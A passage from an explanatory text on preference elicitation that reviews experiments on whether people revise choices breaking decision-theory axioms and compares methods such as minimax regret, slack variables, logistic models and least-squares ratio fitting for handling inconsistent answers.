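2. **The conflict.** After the last question, a screen says, "Two of your answers point in different directions." It shows the prices and the choice side by side, with the full description of each apartment. Below are three buttons of equal size: "Change my prices", "Change my choice" and "Keep both". The program selects none of them in advance.
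3. **The new answer.** If the user wants to change the prices, the program asks for them again with empty boxes and hides the earlier choice. The user enters €880 for Elm Street and €910 for Mill Road.
4. **The effect.** The next screen says, "Mill Road moves from fourth to second in your ranking", and offers "Undo" and "Continue". Undo restores the old prices and the old ranking, and it remains available until the user finishes. If the new prices conflict with another answer, the program records this but doesn't start a second round of repairs.
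5. **Keeping both.** If the user chooses "Keep both", the program asks for a reason, which they can skip: "They're about equally good", "It depends" or "I'm not sure". Someone who chooses "It depends" can explain that they would prefer Mill Road only if they had to go to the office every day. The program can then ask how often they expect to do so. Otherwise, it keeps both answers, shows both apartments near each other in the results and doesn't raise the conflict again.
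6. **The final review.** The user sees the complete ranking and a list of any answers they changed, with the old and new versions. They can reopen any answer, including ones that caused no conflict.

The "Keep both" button matters most for people like those who refused to make repairs in Lenert and colleagues' study. Without it, someone who has a good reason for both answers has to give a false one or look uncooperative. Some people will press it just to finish sooner, so the program should record how long they spent on the screen. If most users keep both answers whenever a price conflicts with a choice, the designer should look for a fault in the price question before blaming the users.

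## Judging whether a revised answer is a better one

When a user of the apartment finder changes two prices to match a later choice, the contradiction disappears. The new prices may be closer to what the apartments are worth to the user, or the user may have changed them because the screen seemed to prompt a change. A designer can't tell which happened by counting contradictions, because the count falls by one either way. The best evidence comes from experiments in which economists let people revise their choices between gambles when those choices broke axioms, the basic rules of decision theory, such as transitivity.

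### The case for considered answers

The statistician Leonard Savage found that two of his own choices between gambles broke an axiom of his theory. He changed one of them and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Preferences are subjective, so in one sense they can't be wrong, but Savage thought they could be in a subtler sense.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) argue in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that revised answers should be closer to the preferences that matter for a person's welfare. In their view, these are the preferences the person would hold after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. No experiment can create those conditions, but showing people two conflicting answers side by side comes closer than asking each question once.

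Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the last step could fail. Suppose a repair screen makes a user think hard about rent and travel time but doesn't mention noise. The user has deliberated more, but may end up further from the choice they would make after considering everything. The argument also assumes that full deliberation would lead a person to one set of preferences. If people construct their preferences as they answer, careful thought could lead the same person to different preferences depending on where they start.

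People may also revise their answers because they feel pressure to. Participants in experiments may guess what the researcher wants and do it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone told that two of their answers conflict can easily guess that they are supposed to make them agree. Explaining the axiom more clearly helps people understand what they are accepting, but it also makes the expected answer more obvious.

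### Students reconsider their retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues designed a revision procedure to limit this pressure and tried it on 596 students at Cornell University. The students made hypothetical choices between investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the procedure.

Many questions presented the same choice in different ways. In one version, students compared these two plans:

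- a 50% chance of $150,000 a year, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000
- a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000

Another question presented the same plans as two-stage investments with the same overall chances. The students' choices changed with the presentation, though they shouldn't have. For one pair of plans, 25% of the returning students chose a particular plan in the two-stage version, and 43% chose it when the question gave the overall chances.

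When a student's answers to such a pair differed, the program showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students who thought the answers should match could pick either plan for both questions. They could also change their minds and keep both original answers, or reverse both. If the answers formed a cycle, the program invited the student to rank the options, but the student could tick a box to refuse.

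About half of the prompts about pairs of answers were placebos, which asked the same question when the two answers already agreed. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the consistent ones.

So students didn't change their answers merely because someone asked about them. But the placebos can't rule out pressure to be consistent. Students would change inconsistent pairs and leave consistent ones alone whether they were correcting real mistakes or trying to please the researcher with matching answers.

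The table shows the returning students' inconsistencies as a share of those possible:

| | Session 1, start | Session 1, end | Session 2, start | Session 2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage and overall chances | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| With and without an earlier decision | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |

Cycles fell further, from 38.1% of those possible at the start to 5.3% at the end.

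The last row covers the one axiom on which consistency didn't improve. Under this axiom, a later choice between a safe and a risky investment shouldn't depend on whether the person earlier had to decide whether to give up a guaranteed income. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some students compared their later options with the income they had turned down. The lack of improvement counts against the idea that students only wanted to look consistent, since they could have removed these contradictions too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because changing an answer to fix one pair can create a conflict with another question.

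Agreement between the two sessions also helps show whether revision improved the answers. A student who picks one option 80% of the time and the other 20% will give matching answers in the two sessions 68% of the time. If the student resolves contradictions within a session by keeping one of the conflicting answers at random, both percentages stay the same. In the experiment, agreement between sessions was 68.1% for the first answers and 72.2% for the final ones. Revision therefore seems to have moved students slightly towards answers they would still give a few weeks later.

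About two-thirds of the first session's improvement also lasted through the break, even though most students then faced different sums of money. Benjamin and colleagues think students had learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies. Trying harder could help people express what they want, but it could also just make them better at giving matching answers.

In 45.7% of the cases where students revised a pair, they said they had made a mistake. In 38.4%, they chose the reason "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues interpret this reason as students coming to understand their preferences better. But it literally describes a new preference, so the old answer may have been right when the student gave it. Fewer than 1% of the reasons mentioned what the experimenters wanted, but people trying to please may not admit it.

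### Letting people choose the axioms first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce the pressure by confronting people only with axioms they had chosen themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a diagram of coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. They could let the axiom determine a later choice or make that choice themselves.

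The participants then chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations of the axioms. Finally, the participants saw each case where their choices broke an axiom they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

To check whether people would accept any rule a researcher showed them, Nielsen and Rehbeck added control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. Under the control for transitivity, someone who has chosen A over B and B over C is given C when the options are A and C. Participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time. But selecting an axiom didn't make people any more likely to follow it.

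The table shows how many people selected each axiom and what they did about their violations. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few people made other changes.

| Axiom | What it requires | Selected the axiom | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
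| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chances of reaching each amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | Don't switch when the same third gamble is mixed into both options | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Don't switch when a part that both gambles share is replaced | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
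| Consistency | Make the same choice each time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Overall, participants changed their choices in 47% of violations and dropped the axiom in 13%. With the control axioms, they changed their choices in 20% and dropped the axiom in 35%, so they weren't simply obeying whichever axiom they were shown.

The 47% figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, since dominance alone accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. Dominance was also the most popular axiom, yet people rarely changed their choices to fit it. Some probably didn't see how it applied to their gambles, so an unrevised answer isn't necessarily a considered one.

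Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people gives more reason to doubt that revised answers are better. It tested only independence and, as a control, its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit each one in 31% of violations. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% and 17%). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). At least some of these revisions look more like doing what the screen seemed to suggest than correcting a mistake.

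### People who keep their violations

In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many people don't want to revise. They studied a form of independence with questions like the two below, in which the number on a randomly drawn ticket determines the prize:

| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, option S | €20 | €20 | €20 |
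| Question 1, option R | €30 | €0 | €20 |
| Question 2, option S | €20 | €20 | €0 |
| Question 2, option R | €30 | €0 | €0 |

In each question, tickets 26–100 pay the same whichever option the person picks. Under Savage's axiom, these tickets shouldn't affect the choice, so a person should pick S twice or R twice. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to pick S in the first question, where it guarantees €20, and R in the second, where neither option guarantees a payment.

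Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments against the choices they had made, and violations of the axiom persisted. But only 29 people took part, and their choices were hypothetical. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, these participants rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling. Most of them still followed the axiom in one of the two problems, so evidently people don't always act on the argument they find more compelling.

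Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first test in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. People who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument, and people who had followed it read Allais's. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 switched to following it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it, so the number of violations barely changed. Before the arguments, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse, which neither argument supported. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second study by Humphrey and Kruse, in 2025, also found that people often kept their violations.

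In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data one axiom at a time. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms that people revised their choices to fit significantly more often than the matching control. This is weak evidence that violations of the other axioms were deliberate, because few people selected the controls, and the consistency control produced only seven violations to compare with. Participants also corrected 79% of their violations of the real consistency axiom, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate rejection of it.

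Bayle and colleagues also tested the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its control, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. The online participants, like those in the laboratory, corrected a larger share of their axiom violations than of their control violations, but they left most violations uncorrected. Many of them may not have understood the task or paid much attention to it, since 51% selected the control axiom.

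Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make it easier to reject an axiom. They left out the control axioms and called the real ones "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. They also picked gambles that gave people a reason to break the axioms, such as these:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
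| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but gamble 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and gamble 2 only 38%, so the dominance axiom favours gamble 1. However, someone who takes gamble 1 could get nothing and know that gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly choose gamble 2.

Herweg and colleagues' main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. They called a violation a mistake if the person corrected their choices and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it. About a quarter of all cases fit either definition, and 70% of those were intentional. Dominance was the exception, with about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

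The 70% may be too high. People had to click a button to make changes, so someone who was tired and had already turned down the assistant could change nothing and be counted as an intentional violator. Others may have turned the assistant down because they prefer to make their own choices, regardless of what they thought of the axiom. People who corrected their choices but still didn't want the assistant were counted as neither intentional nor mistaken violators, although some of them had probably made mistakes.

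### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the different gambles the studies used. Bayle and colleagues point out that two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity tests probably included an option that was clearly better than the others. Anyone who gave circular answers on those tests had probably not been paying attention, and could easily see the mistake afterwards. Herweg and colleagues chose gambles where a wish to avoid regret could produce a cycle, and found more intentional violations of transitivity than mistakes. The same people might well correct the first kind of cycle and defend the second.

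The studies also differ in what people read before revising. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a simple abstract rule can be seductive when people aren't given reasons for breaking it. Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, gave participants those reasons. The control axioms may have had a similar effect to omitting the reasons, by making the real axioms look sensible in comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and Herweg and colleagues' experiment have four axioms in common. Participants selected each of these at least 82% of the time in the first experiment, while in the second the rates ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, although some of the axioms were worded differently.

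The experiments also differ in whom they include. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it. Their results therefore leave out people who rejected the axiom from the start and broke it on purpose, which makes violations look more like mistakes. Herweg and colleagues included these people, and let everyone review all their choices about an axiom together instead of one conflict at a time. Someone who sees that they broke an axiom twice in the same way may conclude that they don't want to follow it.

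Difficulty could also matter. Bayle and colleagues note that dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which makes violations harder to recognise. These are also the three axioms for which people most often left the conflict unresolved. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Herweg and colleagues avoided such mixtures and still found many violations that people kept.

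The experiments differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. They do suggest that people readily correct a contradiction when there is no reason for it, but much less readily when they can see a reason for both answers.

### Consequences for a repair screen

Even when a screen shows both answers the same way, its wording can suggest a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues told students that they had chosen one option in one question, "but" the other option in another. They now recommend "and", because "but" hints that the person got something wrong. The apartment finder could display, "You would pay up to €950 for Elm Street and €850 for Mill Road, and you chose Mill Road when both cost €800. Would you like to change any of these answers?" This is more neutral than announcing that the answers conflict.

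Placebo prompts can show whether the screen itself makes people change their answers. In the apartment finder, a placebo would have the same question and buttons but display prices and a choice that already agree. If users change 15% of these answers, many of their changes to conflicting answers are probably meaningless too.

Because ordinary placebos can't detect pressure to be consistent, a designer should add another comparison. Half of the test users could see their conflicting answers with the usual message, and the other half could get a chance to review theirs without it. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman in which people could revise some of their earlier choices without any mention of an axiom. An index of consistency, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. If 20% of the apartment finder's users resolve a conflict without the message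 and 45% with it, the message accounts for the 25-point difference. Some of those additional users will have noticed a real mistake because of the message, and others will have felt pushed. Asking them later whether they want to go back to their first answer, which Benjamin and colleagues also suggest, could help separate the two groups.

These checks take up users' time. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebos because they expected people to tire of revising. In a version of their experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. It seems best to run most placebos with paid testers before launch, and to show ordinary users only the few conflicts that affect their results.

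People's reasons for not revising their answers support offering a "Keep both" button. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study left a pair of answers inconsistent, 56.8% of their reasons were that the situations differed enough to justify it, and 24.9% were that some options were equally good. People who vary their answers on purpose also have no mistake to correct.

The program should store the first answer, the revised answer and the exact wording the user saw in between, then work out its recommendations from each answer. If the Mill Road apartment comes first either way, the program doesn't need to decide which answer is better. If the recommendation changes, the type of conflict is a reasonable guide to which answer to use. The revised answer deserves more weight when the first has no plausible reason behind it, for example when the user said they would pay more for an apartment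 with a broken lift than for the same one with a working lift. When the user could have good reasons for both answers, the program should show both recommended apartments.

A program that stores users' answers can also test the revisions by asking the original questions again a few weeks later, without mentioning the repair. If most of the users who changed their prices now give figures close to the revised ones, the repair captured a lasting preference. If their new figures are closer to the original ones, the designer should stop treating revised answers as corrections.

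## Fitting a utility function to answers that still disagree

Some answers will still conflict, because users may never see a repair screen or can choose to keep both answers when they do. A program that must make a recommendation then has to look for the utility function that best fits the answers. Its recommendation can depend on how it handles the answers that don't fit.

### Why one wrong answer can exclude the right function

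The simplest approach is to discard every utility function that contradicts an answer, as in the earlier example with flights. Many programs that do this use minimax regret to choose what to recommend. For each option, the program calculates the most the user could lose by taking it instead of a better one, under any weights that still fit the answers. It then recommends the option with the smallest maximum loss.

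Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, illustrate this with four sandwiches. A higher price score means a cheaper sandwich.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Before asking any questions, the program recommends ham. The user could lose at most 3 points, if only flavour matters and duck would have been better. A common rule is to compare the recommended option with the one that could beat it by the most, so the program asks the user to compare ham and duck.

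Suppose the user's true weights are 0.9 for flavour and 0.1 for price. Duck is then worth 9 points to them and ham only 7, but they pick ham by mistake:

1. Ham is at least as good as duck only if the weight on flavour is 0.7 or less. The program discards all higher weights, including the true one.
2. Cheese is now the option that could beat ham by the most. The user correctly picks ham, and the program discards weights below 0.5.
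3. For every weight between 0.5 and 0.7, no sandwich beats ham. The largest possible loss is now 0, so the program stops.

The user loses 2 points, although the program has calculated that they can't lose any. The two answers don't contradict each other, and no later answer could bring back the true weight.

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of wrong answers in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, using simulated users who answered wrongly 10% of the time. With 1,000 options, minimax regret found the best one in 60% of runs when there were three criteria and in 28% when there were six. With three criteria, it asked 4.6 questions on average. The chance of answering that many without a mistake is about 62%, so the method succeeded about as often as we would expect if any mistake made it miss the best option.

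When wrong answers cause a contradiction, there may be no utility function that fits every answer. Suppose only two utility functions are possible, and they predict different answers to all three questions the program asks. If two of the user's answers fit the first function and one fits the second, each function contradicts at least one answer, so hard constraints rule out both.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each function from the same answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first function and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the second. If the two functions were equally likely at the start, the first has a probability of 0.081/(0.081 + 0.009), or 90%, after these answers.

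### Putting a price on each violation

A program can also let the fitted function violate some answers, but at a price. ARNAULD, the system that learns how people want software controls laid out, does this with slack variables. For each answer, Gajos and Weld require that:

cost of the rejected layout − cost of the chosen layout ≥ *m* − *ξ*

The margin, *m*, is the same for all answers, and a larger margin means the function separates the chosen layouts more clearly from the rejected ones. The slack, *ξ*, is how far a particular answer falls short of the margin. ARNAULD chooses the weights that maximise *m* − *α* × (the sum of all the slack), where *α* sets how heavily slack is penalised. Because slack can be as large as necessary, the program has a solution even when answers contradict each other.

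Minimising total slack can violate a correct answer and keep a mistaken one. Suppose the sandwich user picks ham over duck by mistake, then correctly picks duck over fish and fish over ham, which creates a cycle. If we ignore the margin, the total slack is smallest when the weight on flavour is 0.7. Ham and duck then score 7 and fish scores 6.8, so the function violates only a correct answer, "fish over ham", by 0.2 points. The true weight of 0.9 would violate only the mistaken answer, "ham over duck", but by 2 points.

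More answers can correct this, but they need to be about the right things. Gajos and Weld simulated a user with known weights and flipped 10% of the answers. They compared two rules for choosing questions:

- The outcome-based rule looks at the layouts the program would currently produce and questions the trade-offs in them.
- The weight-based rule tries to narrow down all 40 or so weights evenly.

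Both rules led to layouts almost as good as the ideal ones after about 25 questions when the answers contained no errors. With errors, the outcome-based rule still reached that quality, but the weight-based rule did noticeably worse. Gajos and Weld explain that the weight-based rule spreads its questions evenly, so it takes too long to return to the weights that a wrong answer has affected. This explanation is plausible, though the results are averages of only ten runs.

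Other methods set a limit on errors instead of a price:

- *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) allows every answer to be off by up to a fixed amount.
- Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, limit the total error across all answers.
- Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair limit the number of wrong answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explains that they do this with "flip" variables, which can reverse a past answer.

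The user who picked ham over duck was off by 2 points. Allowing each answer to be off by 0.5 points would suit close choices, but it would exclude this user's true weight because it only raises the upper limit from 0.7 to 0.75. A total allowance of 2 points would keep the true weight, and so would allowing one error of any size. Vayanos and colleagues argue that limiting only the number of errors is too cautious, because it allows for very unlikely errors. Their argument is reasonable if most errors occur in close choices, but someone who misreads a question can make a large error.

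### Logistic models of choice

In the Bayesian example, the user had the same chance of error on every question. The kidney studies found that people change their answers mostly when the options are close. The logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, allows for this. If *V* is the utility of an option and *σ* measures how noisy the person's answers are, then:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/*σ*))

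With *σ* equal to 1 point, the sandwich user has a 12% chance of wrongly choosing ham over duck, which is 2 points better. The chance of wrongly choosing ham over fish is 35%, because fish is only 0.6 points better.

The choice of model can change the outcome of a Bayesian update. Suppose again that two answers fit the first function and one fits the second, but this time the first two questions were close and the third was not. The first function gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 60% and 5%, and the second gives them 40%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying gives 0.018 for the first function and 0.152 for the second. The first function therefore has a probability of only 11%, although it fits more of the answers.

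A program can also use this model to estimate the size of utility differences from choices alone. If someone picks A over B 80% of the time, the difference in utility is about 1.4*σ*. But if every answer fits one function, the answers become more probable as *σ* shrinks towards zero, so they can't determine how large the differences are compared with the noise. A few reversals on close pairs would therefore give the program more information about the size of the differences than perfectly consistent answers do.

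Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate *σ* and the utility of money together from choices between lotteries. They look for the values that make the observed choices most probable, but require that more money is never worse and that each extra euro is worth no more than the last. In their simulations, these requirements gave better results than using the choices alone. If someone picks €30 over €40 by mistake, the first requirement also prevents the program from fitting the answer as a preference for less money. But the second requirement would bias the results for someone who enjoys risk.

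The logistic model also assumes that choices become easier the further apart the options are. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that people are most confident when options are a moderate distance apart, because closer options are hard to tell apart and people may have no common basis for comparing more distant ones. The usual version of the model favours asking about distant options, so it may choose some questions that people answer unreliably.

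Bayesian methods used to be too slow for many interactive programs. When Gajos and Weld compared ARNAULD's method with a Bayesian one in 2005, the two produced essentially the same weights. But with 40 weights, the Bayesian method needed about 40 seconds for an accurate answer, while ARNAULD took no more than 0.2 seconds. Faster computers have made the delay less of a problem, so the choice now depends more on whether a designer wants probabilities.

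### Keeping all the plausible functions

Escamocher and colleagues' program draws 4,000 sets of weights at random and counts how many answers each one contradicts, without estimating probabilities. It keeps every set that contradicts at most two more answers than the best set, then asks the user to compare options that different sets recommend. It stops when all the remaining sets recommend the same option.

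In the earlier example, the user wrongly picked ham over duck and then correctly picked ham over cheese. The true weight contradicts one of these answers, while weights between 0.5 and 0.7 contradict neither. The true weight is therefore within two mistakes of the best-fitting weights, and the program would keep asking questions.

In the simulations with 10% errors, this method found the best option in 97–100% of runs, as did a Bayesian method. It took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6–5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. Both methods asked about twice as many questions as minimax regret, or more. In a separate test with four criteria, accuracy fell to 94% when 20% of answers were wrong and to 88% when 25% were.

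The simulated users made mistakes equally often on easy and difficult questions, but real people make most of theirs when two options are almost equally good to them, and a mistake then usually matters less. The simulations also assumed that a weighted sum could represent the user's preferences exactly.

Adam and Destercke use possibility theory, which gives each set of weights a score from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is. Each answer comes with a level of confidence, which either the user or the designer can set. Weights that fit the answer get a score of 1, and the others get 1 minus the confidence. Suppose the sandwich user mistakenly picks fish over duck with a confidence of 0.7, then correctly picks duck over ham with a confidence of 0.9:

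| Weight on flavour | Fish over duck | Duck over ham | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The true weight, 0.9, is now in the most plausible group, although the first answer contradicts it. The highest score for any weight is 0.3, and Adam and Destercke measure inconsistency as the difference between that score and 1, here 0.7.

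One test of the method used 200 simulated users who answered at random 30% of the time. The program stopped when it found a contradiction. On a scale from 0 to 1, its recommendations were worse than the best option by an average of 0.044 with a confidence of 0.7, and by 0.105 with hard constraints. The program didn't repair any answers, so the improvement came from being more cautious and stopping before further mistakes made the recommendations worse.

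These methods can rank sets of weights in the same way. If the chance of error is the same for every question, Bayes' rule makes a set of weights less probable with each answer the set contradicts. At an error rate of 10%, each contradiction divides its probability by 9. Possibility theory also ranks the weights by how many answers they contradict if every answer has the same confidence and the program multiplies the scores instead of taking the lowest. So the choice between the methods mostly affects when to stop and how to combine the recommendations of the remaining weights.

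### Fitting ratio judgements

When people answer with ratios, the program can use the size of each error. In the three answers from the beginning, A is 2 times as valuable as B, B is 10 times as valuable as C, and A is 100 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is 20 times as valuable as C, not 100.

The standard way to combine them is least squares on logarithms. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so that answers twice as high and half as high as the fitted ratio count as equally large errors. The program then chooses values *w* for the items that make this sum as small as possible:

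(log 2 − log(*w*_A/*w*_B))² + (log 10 − log(*w*_B/*w*_C))² + (log 100 − log(*w*_A/*w*_C))²

In the fitted utility function, A is worth about 58 times as much as C, and B about 17 times as much. The direct answer puts A at 100 times C, and the route through B puts it at 20 times. Their geometric mean is √(20 × 100), or about 45, but the fit gives the direct answer more weight. The route through B combines two answers, so it contains two errors. If all answers are equally accurate, its squared error on the logarithmic scale is twice as large on average, so it should get half the weight of the direct answer. That gives (100 × 100 × 20)^(1/3) ≈ 58.

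In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) explain the weights by comparing each answer to an electrical resistor. Two resistors in a row have twice the resistance of one, so the route through B carries half as much current. They also describe an older method by Patrick Harker, which fills in a missing ratio with the geometric mean of all the routes between two items, so long and short routes count equally.

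Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, proved that averaging gives the same result. Any two of the three answers are enough to fix all the values. The three possible pairs put A at 20, 100 and 100 times C, and the geometric mean of these figures is again 58. The same holds for any number of items, as long as the answers connect them all. Greco and colleagues would keep the three figures separate instead of averaging them.

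The simple average of the routes would still be the right choice if the errors for A to B and B to C were each about 30% smaller, on the logarithmic scale, than the error for A to C. This is plausible, because 2 and 10 are probably easier to judge than 100. A designer who has evidence that these errors are smaller can give the A to B and B to C answers more weight in the least-squares fit. Without such evidence, equal weights seem safer.

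### Finding the answer to ask about again

With only three items, the fit can't show which answer is wrong. The two routes from A to C differ by a factor of 5, and least squares divides this equally, so that each answer is off by a factor of 1.7. A fourth item makes it possible to find the error. Suppose the person also compares D with the other three, and that every answer except the one for A and C is consistent with the rest:

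| Pair | Answer | Fitted ratio | Answer is off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| B to C | 10 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| A to C | 100 | 44.7 | 2.2 |
| A to D | 40 | 59.8 | 1.5 |
| B to D | 20 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| C to D | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The answer for A and C has the largest error, so the program should ask about that pair again. The triangles lead to the same conclusion, because the ratios do not multiply consistently in the triangle of A, B and C or in the triangle of A, C and D, and the only answer the two triangles share is the one for A and C.

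However, the wrong answer also shifts the fitted values away from four correct answers. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors, instead of the sum of their squares, avoids this here. It fits the five consistent answers exactly and assigns the whole factor of 5 to the sixth. Moss also recommends methods that outliers affect less.

An answer with a small leftover error can still be unreliable. If only one answer connects two groups of items, no other answer can contradict it, so its leftover error will be zero even if the person typed 1,000 instead of 10. The program should ask for at least one more comparison between the groups before relying on that answer.

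HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), starts with the same kind of least-squares fit, then measures how much of the leftover error comes from triangles and how much from longer loops. Misha Yagudin's four answers, taken alone, form a loop of four items without any triangles, so a program that checked only triangles would detect no inconsistency in them.

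Jiang and colleagues developed the method for combining many people's ratings, such as those of films. They suggest that if most of the inconsistency is in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items ranked far apart can be trusted. In their example, food lovers disagree about how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and how to order caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A program could then recommend something from the preferred group without having to identify the best item.

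They also use the total leftover error to check whether a single ranking makes sense at all. In the example with three items, this error is only 3% of the sum of the squared logarithms, partly because the items differ so much in value. The same contradiction between items of similar value would make up a much larger share, so designers should also look at the typical error of an answer.

Even a good fit can leave a lot of uncertainty. Moss used Gavin Leech's answers to estimate the value of Claude Shannon's paper relative to a reference document. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the reference document's value.

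### Slips and preferences that the model can't express

Whatever fitting method is used, conflicting answers alone can't show whether the person made a slip or has a preference that the model can't express. Take the earlier example of someone who prefers a balcony to a parking space if their commute is short, but the parking space if it is long. A model that adds up points for each feature can't match both answers. Another user might always prefer the balcony, but click the wrong button when the question mentions a long commute. Both users have given the same answers, so every method will produce the same fitted values and the same leftover error for both.

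Slack variables and error rates can hide the problem, because they let the program treat the first user's sincere answer as a mistake. Even when users make no mistakes, the wrong kind of model can exclude the true function. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example in which people distort probabilities as prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, describes. If the program instead assumes that they maximise expected utility, it excludes their true function.

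A larger set of answers can offer clues about why they disagree. In *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (2022), Adam and Destercke look for the largest groups of answers that are consistent with each other. In one of their examples, a person judges options by price and flavour, and puts a weight of 0.7 on whichever is worse. The person's answers seem to give price a weight of 0.7 when price is worse and 0.3 when flavour is worse. The answers fall into two separate groups of about the same size, which suggests that a single weighted sum is the wrong model.

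In another example, three of six answers are wrong. The answers then form four overlapping groups, and nothing shows which group is right. Adam and Destercke conclude that one can distinguish a wrong model from random mistakes, but that it is difficult to identify the individual mistakes. The evidence for the first claim is thin, since it comes from a few constructed examples, and a person whose preferences are close to a weighted sum would probably not produce such clear groups.

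A more flexible model doesn't settle the question either. The program could add a separate value for having both a balcony and a short commute. The model would then fit both answers about the balcony and the parking space, whether the second was sincere or a slip. With enough extra terms, a model can fit every slip a person makes.

The program needs new answers to tell the two users apart. It can repeat both questions later in the session. If the user again chooses the balcony with a short commute and the parking space with a long one, the extra term is probably worth adding. If they choose the balcony with both commutes, the earlier choice of the parking space was more likely a slip. The program should also reword the questions when it repeats them, because a user who misreads a question the same way twice will look like one with a real preference.

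## Calibrating the scale across questions and people

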